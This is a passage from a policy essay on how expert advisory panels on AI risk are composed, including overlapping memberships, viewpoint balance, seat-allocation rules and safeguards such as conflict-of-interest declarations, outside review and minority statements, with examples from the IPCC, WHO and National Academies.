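Four of the 60 panel members on the European Commission's list are in the table. Another six informally reviewed parts of the safety report, according to Bengio and colleagues: Markus Anderljung, Miles Brundage, Adam Gleave, José Hernández-Orallo, Marius Hobbhahn and Ó hÉigeartaigh. Together, the ten make up a sixth of the EU panel.

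Ten of the EU panel's 60 members helped with the report. On a loose count, 17 of the 60 are close to AI safety, and all of the ten except Heintz are in that group. This is unsurprising for a report on AI safety.

Some officials also have ties to more than one of these efforts. Amandeep Singh Gill, who coordinates the UN panel's secretariat, was the UN's nominee to comment on the safety report, according to a list the British government published in July 2025. The EU's nominee was Juha Heikkilä, an adviser at the AI Office, which the EU panel advises.

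Governments risk counting the same opinion several times. Bengio worked on the safety report and belongs to both the UN and EU panels, and the UN panel repeatedly cites the report. If a minister reads in the report that AI could escape human control, and then hears the same from both panels, she might think that three groups of experts had reached this conclusion separately. If the report made a mistake, the panels could easily repeat it.

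At least six of the safety report's 33 writers also co-wrote the Delphi study. If the report's next edition cites the study as evidence of what experts believe, it will be citing work partly by its own writers.

Having the same experts on several bodies also limits the range of people who shape the advice. But Bengio, who has the final say over the safety report, has only one vote in 60 on the EU panel.

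Having the same people serve on several bodies also has advantages. Someone who knows what the other bodies are doing can stop them from repeating one another's work. Few people know this subject well, so a rule against serving on more than one body would force some to choose less knowledgeable members.

### Does a panel's membership change its conclusions?

The leanings of an advisory body's members probably affect its advice when they have to make a judgement that the evidence doesn't settle. There is little direct research on this, and none of it seems to be about AI.

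Simple arithmetic shows how large the effect could be. Take a panel of 40 on which everyone holds one of the two estimates from the older forecasting study, 20% or 0.12%. With 25 worried members and 15 sceptics, the median estimate is 20%. If ten of the worried members give up their seats to sceptics, the median drops to 0.12%. The average changes much less:

- with 25 worried members, it is (25 × 20% + 15 × 0.12%) / 40 = 12.5%
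- with 15 worried members, it is (15 × 20% + 25 × 0.12%) / 40 = 7.6%

Real panels have members with views in between, and they usually write a report instead of voting on a number. Changing the members is more likely to affect which risks come first in the report and how strongly it describes them.

The best evidence of cause and effect comes from Congress. Furnas and colleagues found that when control of a committee passed from Republicans to Democrats, the committee's documents contained an average of 196 more citations to science in the following two-year term. The committee's subject stayed the same, so the change of control is a likely cause. However, these committees are made up of politicians rather than expert advisers, and the result concerns the evidence they cited, not their conclusions.

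The evidence on expert committees is mostly individual cases. Feinstein and Hemel studied four cases in which a president's appointees used a committee as a counterweight to career staff. This worked in two, a Pentagon committee on women in the armed forces under Bill Clinton and a committee on childhood lead poisoning under George W. Bush. In a third, on the detention of migrant families under Obama, career staff blocked the committee's reforms. The fourth, on air pollution under Trump, was still unresolved when they wrote.

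Committees don't always give the answer an administration might want. In 2001 Christine Todd Whitman, George W. Bush's head of the Environmental Protection Agency, asked an advisory committee to review the Clinton administration's strict limit on arsenic in drinking water. The committee agreed with the agency's career scientists, and Whitman adopted the limit. The evidence on arsenic was fairly strong, so the members' leanings may have had less influence.

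Showing that an administration has changed a committee's members is much easier than showing that it has changed the committee's advice. Between 2017 and 2020, the share of academics on the Environmental Protection Agency's Science Advisory Board fell from 79% to 47%, while industry's share rose from 6% to 22%, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Scientific Integrity of Federal Advisory Committees* (2020). These figures don't show whether the new board reached different conclusions than the old one would have.

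The AI bodies offer only a rough comparison. The National AI Advisory Committee put existing harms ahead of existential risk in 2023, while the UN panel warned of possible catastrophe in 2026. Few members of either body specialised in AI safety, so the number of safety specialists can't explain much of the difference. Bengio's position as co-chair of the UN panel might explain some of it, but AI had also become far more capable in those three years.

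## Should expert panels be balanced by viewpoint, and what else could make their advice trustworthy?

A panel should usually include people who hold each well-supported view of its subject, but giving every view equal weight or allocating seats by political party tends to make its advice worse. Balance matters most when experts disagree about the evidence or when a question involves value judgments, and both are true of AI risk. Safeguards such as outside review and published declarations of interests can make advice more trustworthy regardless of who sits on the panel, though each has failed at some point.

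### What balance is good for

Experts with similar backgrounds can all miss the same thing. In March 2020 the World Health Organization (WHO) told the public that COVID-19 was not airborne. Its advisers on the question came mostly from hospital infection control, a field that had long taught that such diseases spread mainly through large droplets, which soon fall to the ground. Aerosol scientists, who study tiny particles suspended in air, disagreed. A public appeal to take airborne spread seriously drew the support of 239 researchers that July. The WHO took many more months to fully accept their view. With more aerosol scientists among its advisers, it would probably have changed its advice sooner.

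Technical advice also contains choices that no experiment can settle, such as how much evidence of danger is enough to justify a warning about an AI model. In *The Fifth Branch* (1990), Sheila Jasanoff studied the scientists who advise American environmental and drug regulators. She found that scientists and officials in effect negotiate where the science ends and the policy begins. If everyone on a panel has the same values, nobody may notice that the panel has made a value judgment.

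The other argument for balance is about legitimacy. Oweke points out that governments trust advisory bodies they see as responsive to their priorities and representative of different countries. If scientists ignore governments completely, nobody uses their findings, but too much government interference makes the science less credible. A minister can more easily dismiss a report if nobody who shares her doubts helped write it. This is a good reason to include doubters, although a report that everyone accepts can still be wrong.

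There is little direct evidence that adjusting the number of seats improves advice. Walters cites a study suggesting that worries about numerical balance may be overstated for the committee that advises Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, on which treatments to cover.

### False balance, party quotas and delegates

Much of the research on false balance is about journalism. Maxwell and Jules Boykoff examined 636 articles on global warming that four leading American newspapers published between 1988 and 2002. About 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that people were contributing to warming and the view that it was entirely natural, although scientists were far from evenly divided.

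Presenting one expert from each side can mislead readers even when they have seen how many experts hold each view. In experiments that Derek Koehler published in 2016, people saw how many economists on a panel agreed or disagreed with a statement, and some also read a comment from one economist on each side. Those who read the comments thought the economists agreed less, even when the numbers showed that nearly all of them were on one side.

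Unlike people quoted in a newspaper, panel members can question one another for months, so a weak argument may not survive. It is more likely to get undue weight in the final report if the report gives each side a paragraph without saying how good the evidence is or how many members agree.

Party quotas would cause a different problem. Suppose a law gave Republicans and Democrats six seats each on a 12-member panel about testing AI. If AI experts resembled the American scientists in the 2009 Pew survey, 55% would be Democrats, 32% independents and 6% Republicans. Each Republican would be about nine times as likely to get a seat as each Democrat (55 / 6 = 9.2), and independents would get none. The six Republicans might be excellent, but officials would have to choose them from a much smaller pool.

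Panel members appointed for their opinion also have a reason to keep it. If someone appointed as a panel's sceptic about AI catastrophe changes her mind after reading the evidence, the panel becomes unbalanced. She might lose her seat, or at least disappoint the people who nominated her. Brown (2008), in *Fairly Balanced*, calls this kind of representation the "delegate model". He thinks it suits a legislature, where members bargain and vote, better than a committee whose members are supposed to learn from one another.

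### Brown's alternative

Brown, a political theorist, wants committees to balance perspectives instead of interests. An interest usually comes with a goal, such as cheaper permits for start-ups. A perspective consists of the questions, concerns and knowledge that people acquire through training or experience. A nurse who uses an AI diagnosis tool every day could tell a panel how it fails on a busy ward without having to represent nurses or hold any particular opinion about regulation.

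Brown's main complaint about the American system is that officials judge experts by their qualifications and representatives by whose interests they serve, although people in either role can have both expertise and interests. Agencies also apply this distinction inconsistently. GAO's *Federal Advisory Committees*, a review by Congress's auditors, criticised agencies for appointing experts as "representatives" of their own fields, which exempted those experts from the conflict-of-interest checks. Brown found that two football players on a presidential council on volunteering officially represented "athletics".

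Brown's model is the National Academies, whose *Policy on Composition and Balance, Conflicts of Interest, and Independence for Committees* (2025) allows members to hold strong views as long as they remain "open to new learning", but excludes anyone whose mind nothing could change. It also says that a committee with such members may need others with contrasting views.

Finding out who has an open mind is hard without asking people what they think. According to Brown, a 2005 National Academies report said that a candidate's party was no more relevant than hair colour or height. But the same report said that members, once appointed, should describe their political opinions to staff and colleagues in private, so that the Academies could add people to balance strong views. Brown sees nothing wrong with asking, as long as the public can scrutinise the selection.

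His approach would have suited the WHO in 2020, when the missing perspective belonged to a recognisable scientific field. It works less well for AI risk, because researchers with the same background often disagree about it. A panel with a good mix of disciplines could still consist entirely of people who are worried about the risk. To avoid that, officials have to look at what candidates have said or written about it, as well as their CVs.

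### The "gold standard science" order

On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, an order on how federal agencies use science. It lists nine principles, including reproducible results, openness about uncertainty and "unbiased peer review". Agencies must consider dissenting viewpoints and protect employees who want to discuss "alternative scientific opinions". They must also weigh each piece of evidence by its quality and relevance.

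The order doesn't require balanced committees or equal weight for every opinion. Officials who follow the rule on weighing evidence should be able to hear a dissenter out and still reject a badly supported claim.

The argument has been mainly about enforcement. Each agency head picks a senior political appointee to run the process for investigating alleged violations. The appointee can have scientific information corrected and can refer employees for discipline. The appointee may consult scientists when setting up the process, but isn't required to. Unless another law provides otherwise, this process is the only way to handle a complaint.

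Professors David Michaels and Wendy Wagner wrote in *Science* that the order "officially empowers political appointees to override conclusions" of government scientists, according to *Ruse or Reform?* (Taylor, 2025). By the time *Nature* (2025) covered the dispute, nearly 4,900 scientists and others had signed an open letter calling the policy a "Fool's Gold" standard.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, replied that the critics cared more about their preferred policies than about rigorous procedures, and that the people's appointees should help direct taxpayer-funded research. Taylor notes that he didn't directly answer the criticism of the enforcement process. Holden Thorp, the editor of Science, thought the worry about misuse was logical but also blamed scientists, because journals had been slow to retract bad papers and some researchers had been defensive about their mistakes.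 Days later he called the administration hypocritical, after a government report on vaccines cited studies that didn't exist.

The critics have the better argument about enforcement. The order protects a scientist who disagrees with her colleagues, but if she disagrees with the appointee, the appointee runs the process that handles her complaint. But the principles are mostly ordinary good practice, and some agencies may change little. NIH's *Leading in Gold Standard Science* (2025), the plan of the main US agency for medical research, largely presents existing policies as examples of how the agency already complies.

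Under one clause that could matter for AI, agencies should rely on "highly unlikely and overly precautionary" scenarios only if the law requires it or the scenarios are otherwise pertinent to the decision. An official who thinks AI could never escape human control might use this clause to exclude that scenario, while an official who worries about it could reply that it isn't highly unlikely. Agency heads can decide whether the order applies to national security work, so the Commerce Secretary could probably exempt much of CAISI's testing.

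### What changes when the experts disagree

False balance is a serious objection to balanced panels on climate change, because the evidence that people are warming the planet is overwhelming. The objection is much weaker for the chance of an AI catastrophe. In the older forecasting study, the worried group put that chance at 20% and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%, and there is no record of past AI catastrophes to show which group is closer. A panel that left out either group would hide a real disagreement.

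However, experts who disagree about catastrophe can still agree about much else. Testers can check whether a model finds flaws in software, and if several laboratories get the same result, a panel doesn't need a member who denies it. Officials should therefore consider balance separately for each question. A panel might need a wide range of views for its chapter on loss of control and mainly good testers for its chapter on cyberattacks.

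The share of experts who hold a view also doesn't measure the strength of the evidence for it. People who don't hold the view may have studied it and found it weak, or they may never have come across it. Officials can learn from a poll which views exist, but the panel still has to examine the reasons for them.

Experts' risk estimates don't settle what a government should do, either. If the catastrophe in the forecasting study killed everyone, even the sceptics' estimate of 0.12% would mean about 10 million expected deaths (0.0012 × 8 billion people), so a sceptic could still support expensive precautions.

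Roger Pielke Jr.'s *The Honest Broker* (2007) distinguishes between roles that advisers can take. A "science arbiter" answers factual questions, and an "issue advocate" argues for one policy. An "honest broker" sets out the available policies and what each would probably achieve, and leaves the choice to others. Pielke thinks this last role suits subjects where people disagree about values and the science is uncertain. He objects most to "stealth" advocates, who push a policy while claiming only to report the science.

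His advice fits AI risk quite well. A panel could compare a licensing law, voluntary tests and no new rules, and explain what its worried members and its sceptical members expect from each. But the panel would still have to choose which policies to compare, and leaving out a pause in AI development, or the option of doing nothing, would narrow the decision before any minister saw it.

### Twelve seats and three views

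Suppose 50% of the experts on a subject hold view A, 30% hold view B and 20% hold view C, and that a panel has 12 seats. Exact proportions would give the three views 6, 3.6 and 2.4 seats. The table compares rounding those numbers with three other rules.

| Rule | View A (50%) | View B (30%) | View C (20%) | Chance that C gets no seat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional seats | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0% |
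| Equal seats | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0% |
| Random draw | 6 on average | 3.6 on average | 2.4 on average | 6.9% |
| Two seats reserved for each view, the other six drawn at random | 5 on average | 3.8 on average | 3.2 on average | 0% |

**Proportional seating** is best when the panel votes or has to tell a government where the field stands. A minister who hears that ten of the twelve members rejected view C gets a fairly accurate picture of opinion in the field. But the two members who hold view C may struggle to cover every working group, and if one of them is ill or shy, the view may hardly come up.

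**Equal seating** works better for a panel whose job is to set out the arguments, because each side has enough people to develop its case and find flaws in the others. But it is a bad basis for voting. The half of experts who hold view B or C would get eight of the 12 seats, so they could outvote those who hold view A by two to one. An expert who holds view C would also be 2.5 times as likely to get a seat as one who holds view A.

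People can manipulate equal seating by redrawing the groups. If the supporters of A split into two camps of 25% each, there are four views with three seats each, and A's supporters hold six seats instead of four. Proportional seating would give them six seats whether or not they split.

**A random draw** stops officials from picking their allies, and nobody has to ask candidates what they think. But on a small panel, it can leave a minority view with few or no seats. Each of the 12 seats has an 80% chance of going to someone who doesn't hold view C, so the chance that C gets no seats is 0.8^12, or about 6.9%, and the chance that it gets at most one is 27%. The draw produces the proportional result of 6, 4 and 2 only about 7% of the time.

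Larger panels are less likely to leave out view C. The chance falls below 1% with 21 seats and to about one in 7,500 with 40, the size of the UN panel. But a view that only 5% of experts hold would still be missing from 13% of random panels of 40.

Reserving some seats and drawing the rest by lot is a reasonable compromise. Every view gets at least two members, and officials can't choose who fills the other six seats.

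All these rules except the pure draw require someone to decide which views count, and proportional seating also requires an estimate of how many experts hold each one. Walters raises a similar problem with American court rulings that say each affected group should have "some" representation. Judges haven't explained how much is enough or why the shares shouldn't be equal. For AI, the split also depends on who counts as an expert. Safety researchers are much more worried than other academics, so a panel drawn from people who study AI risk would differ from one drawn from people who publish on machine learning.

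### How four advisory bodies protect their advice

The table compares the National Academies with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the WHO's guideline groups, and the European Medicines Agency (EMA), whose scientists assess new drugs for the EU.

| Procedure | National Academies | IPCC | WHO | EMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations of interests | Published with the committee's membership and in its report | Collected but confidential | Summaries published | Published in full online |
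| Recusal or exclusion | Financial conflicts disqualify, with rare exceptions | Conflicts must usually be resolved first | Staff can exclude members or limit their role | Members stay out of certain discussions and votes |
| Outside review | Anonymous to the authors | By experts and governments, with comments published | By outside experts and an internal committee | Companies can ask for a second assessment |
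| Minority statements | Possible but rare | Reports should describe differing views | Experts can record differing views | Dissenting opinions published |
| Confidence levels | No standard scale | Five levels, plus terms for probability | Four levels, plus strong or conditional recommendations | No standard scale |
| Facts and values | Avoids projects that need value judgements | Scientists assess evidence, governments decide policy | One group weighs both | Scientists assess drugs, the European Commission authorises them |

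### Declarations and recusal

Declarations help only if people fill them in properly and someone checks them. The National Academies have had trouble with this for years. *Conflicts of interest among committee members* (Krimsky and Schwab, 2017) found that six of the 20 members of a committee on genetically engineered crops had financial conflicts that its report didn't disclose. A few months later the Academies began printing conflicts in their reports, according to *National Academies Revise Conflict of Interest Policy* (Taylor). They adopted another policy in September 2021, but POGO (2021), a group that monitors the US government, said the policy still let people with problematic interests serve.

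The current rules are stricter than those of most AI panels. Members must disclose any job, paid advisory work or board seat from the past five years with an organisation that has a financial stake in the subject or has taken a public position on an issue central to the committee's work. They must also list their own public statements on such issues. A researcher from an institute that campaigns for AI licences would have to disclose her job there. But she wouldn't have to disclose a research grant from a funder that also supports them, if the funder awarded it on merit and put no restrictions on her work.

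Disclosing a conflict of interest can even make advice worse. In an experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, people guessed the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who earned more if the guesses were too high. When the advisers had to reveal this incentive, they exaggerated more, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. The guessers didn't discount the advice enough to make up for the added exaggeration.

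Secrecy can also damage trust, as the WHO found after the 2009 swine flu pandemic. It had kept the names of its emergency advisers secret, and journalists then discovered that some experts behind its earlier pandemic guidance had taken money from makers of flu drugs. Independent reviewers found no evidence that companies had influenced the WHO's decisions, but criticised the secrecy. The WHO could have avoided much of the suspicion by publishing the names at the start.

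Recusal goes further, because it keeps a member with a conflict of interest out of the decision. Recusal rules need to cover outside experts as well as members. One company fought for years over the rejection of Hopveus, its treatment for alcohol dependence. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice annulled the rejection because an expert whom the European Medicines Agency had consulted was also leading research on a rival product.

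Excluding everyone with a conflict of interest is difficult in a small field. The National Academies allow a member with a conflict only if they can't find an available person with the needed expertise and no conflict, and they must publish the exception. An AI panel that adopted this rule would probably need the exception often if it wanted people who had worked closely with the most advanced models.

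### Outside review

At the National Academies, reviewers get a complete draft and comment on it without the authors knowing who said what. The Academies ask them to judge whether the evidence supports the findings, not whether they agree with the findings. One or two outside experts then judge whether the authors have responded properly, and nobody can release the report until those experts are satisfied. The Academies publish the reviewers' names afterwards but keep the comments confidential.

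The IPCC publishes reviewers' comments and the authors' replies. Outsiders can see which criticisms the authors rejected, although reviewers may be less frank when everyone can read what they wrote.

Neither method catches every error. The IPCC's 2007 report said that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, which was wrong by a wide margin. Reviewers had questioned the passage, but the authors didn't correct it. The error came out after publication and led to an outside investigation of the IPCC and a new policy on conflicts of interest.

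Review also takes time. Oweke puts the IPCC's full cycle at six to seven years, which is far too long for AI. The UN's AI panel can publish short briefs between its annual reports, but these get less scientific scrutiny. A panel that needs to respond to an incident within weeks could ask a few outsiders for a quick review of its brief and publish their comments with it.

### Minority statements and confidence levels

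In *Minority Reports*, Dang (2023) argues that scientists who can't agree should publish a minority report next to the majority's. When a group insists on consensus, its report may include only claims that everyone can accept, and readers can't tell what its members left out. Her best example is the IPCC's 2007 estimate of sea-level rise. The scientists couldn't agree on how much melting polar ice sheets would add, so they left that contribution out, and the sea later rose well beyond the projections. In a minority statement, the scientists who expected a larger rise could have warned governments.

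Experts rarely publish a dissent when they are allowed to. From 1977 to 2013, the US National Institutes of Health ran panels on disputed medical questions and allowed minority reports. Only three of the panels' more than 160 reports included one. Members may have agreed, or majorities may have changed the text to avoid a public dissent. Dang describes a large psychology project that invited critics of the theory it was testing and promised to publish any dissent. Nobody wrote one, because the main paper had dealt with the disagreements.

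Dissenters who write separately can say exactly what they object to. The National Academies' *Minority Statement* (1992), attached to a report on research misconduct, complained that the committee hadn't agreed on a definition of misconduct and that its report put too little emphasis on how institutions should respond to allegations.

Lobbyists may quote a panel's weak dissent as though half the members had written it. Dang cites evidence that even modest scientific dissent reduces public support for environmental policy. A panel can limit the damage by stating how many members support each position. "Ten of the 12 members think this, and two disagree for the following reasons" is more informative than "experts disagree" and less likely to create false balance.

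Confidence levels serve a similar purpose for individual findings. The IPCC uses "very likely" for a probability of at least 90%. David Budescu and colleagues found that ordinary readers interpreted such phrases as much closer to 50–50 than the IPCC intended, and that printing the numbers next to the words reduced the misreading.

The WHO rates the certainty of evidence separately from the strength of its advice, so readers can see when it makes a strong recommendation on weak evidence. Paul Alexander and colleagues found that more than half of the strong recommendations in WHO guidelines from 2007 to 2012 were based on evidence that the WHO itself rated low or very low. There can be good reasons for that, such as a cheap treatment that might prevent many deaths, but the ratings let outsiders ask what the reasons were.

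An AI panel could likewise rate its evidence on loss of control as low-certainty and still recommend precautions because the harm could be so great. People who disagreed would then know whether they were disputing the evidence or the judgement.

### Separate panels for facts and for values

The cleanest way to keep value judgements out of expert advice would be for experts to estimate what each policy would do and for someone else to decide which result is best. The National Academies promise in *Principles and Practices That Guide Our Work* to avoid projects that would require value judgements. Their reviewers also check that reports identify any conclusion that rests mainly on values or on the committee's collective opinion. This second safeguard is sensible because a committee may not be able to avoid value judgements completely.

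Elected politicians normally decide questions of value, but governments can also ask ordinary citizens. Brown's *Citizen Panels and the Concept of Representation* covers bodies such as citizens' juries, in which members of the public hear from experts and then discuss a policy among themselves. In 2016 and 2017 an Irish assembly of 99 citizens, chosen to reflect the population, heard from doctors, lawyers and campaigners about abortion. It recommended a much more liberal law, and in a 2018 referendum 66% of voters chose to remove the constitutional ban. The assembly's conclusions were therefore close to public opinion, though this doesn't prove they were right.

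For AI, experts could estimate how much a three-month delay before releasing a new model would reduce the risk of a serious cyberattack, and how much it would harm patients waiting for a drug that the model might help to find. Citizens could then discuss whether the delay was worth it. The experts would still influence the result by choosing which harms and benefits to estimate, so their panel would need a range of perspectives too.

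Brown also warns against separating the two groups too strictly. Most experts know little outside their own speciality, and people without technical training may notice a bad assumption. He prefers committees where the two groups can question each other and a good chair stops the experts from dominating.

### A panel with most of these safeguards

Procedures can't stop people from accusing a panel of bias. In August 2025 the National Academies began a quick review of the evidence on greenhouse gases, shortly after five researchers handpicked by Energy Secretary Chris Wright had published their report. The Academies' 16-member committee included experts on climate, health and oceans. According to AIP, the committee used peer-reviewed research and more than 200 public comments, and more than a dozen outsiders reviewed its draft.

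The committee concluded that the case for treating the gases as dangerous was stronger than in 2009, when the Environmental Protection Agency first found them dangerous. E&E News' *National Academies clap back at Trump team on climate* reports that several members had worked in the fossil fuel industry. Appointing members with that background is a better way to include different perspectives than seating five of Wright's researchers opposite five mainstream ones, which would have made climate scientists look evenly divided.

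Republicans in Congress still called the review biased. The House Oversight Committee (2026) complained that the Academies had announced the result in the press release that launched the review. If the release treated the main question as settled, the Academies made an avoidable mistake, even though the evidence supports their answer. Inside Climate News' *Fossil-Fuel Funded GOP Leaders* pointed out that the critics had taken donations from fossil fuel interests, and that their spokeswoman didn't say whether the three members of the review panel who had worked for oil and gas companies should have been disqualified too.

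In a separate dispute over a National Academies committee on extreme weather, the House Science Committee (2026) sent a letter asking why a financial conflict of interest disqualifies a committee member while a professional or political one only has to be disclosed. Some members of the weather committee had helped teach judges about climate science, in programmes run by organisations that the Republicans linked to lawsuits against oil companies. The House committee suggested that the Academies adopt rules like FACA's, including fair balance and open meetings. Only four of the weather committee's 36 meetings had been open to the public.

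The question applies equally to AI safety researchers whose institutes campaign for regulation. Disqualifying everyone with a public position would remove many of the people who know most about AI risk, including the best-known sceptics. It makes more sense to disclose the position and also appoint someone who disagrees with it.

The complaint about closed meetings is harder to dismiss. According to the House Oversight Committee's *Comer Demands National Academy of Sciences Turn Over Withheld Documents*, the Academies have refused to give Congress the minutes of some of the greenhouse gas committee's closed meetings or the Academies staff's internal assessments of members' conflicts. Members may speak more freely in private, and staff may write more honest assessments if politicians won't read them. Without those records, though, outsiders can see what members declared but not how the Academies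 decided it was acceptable.
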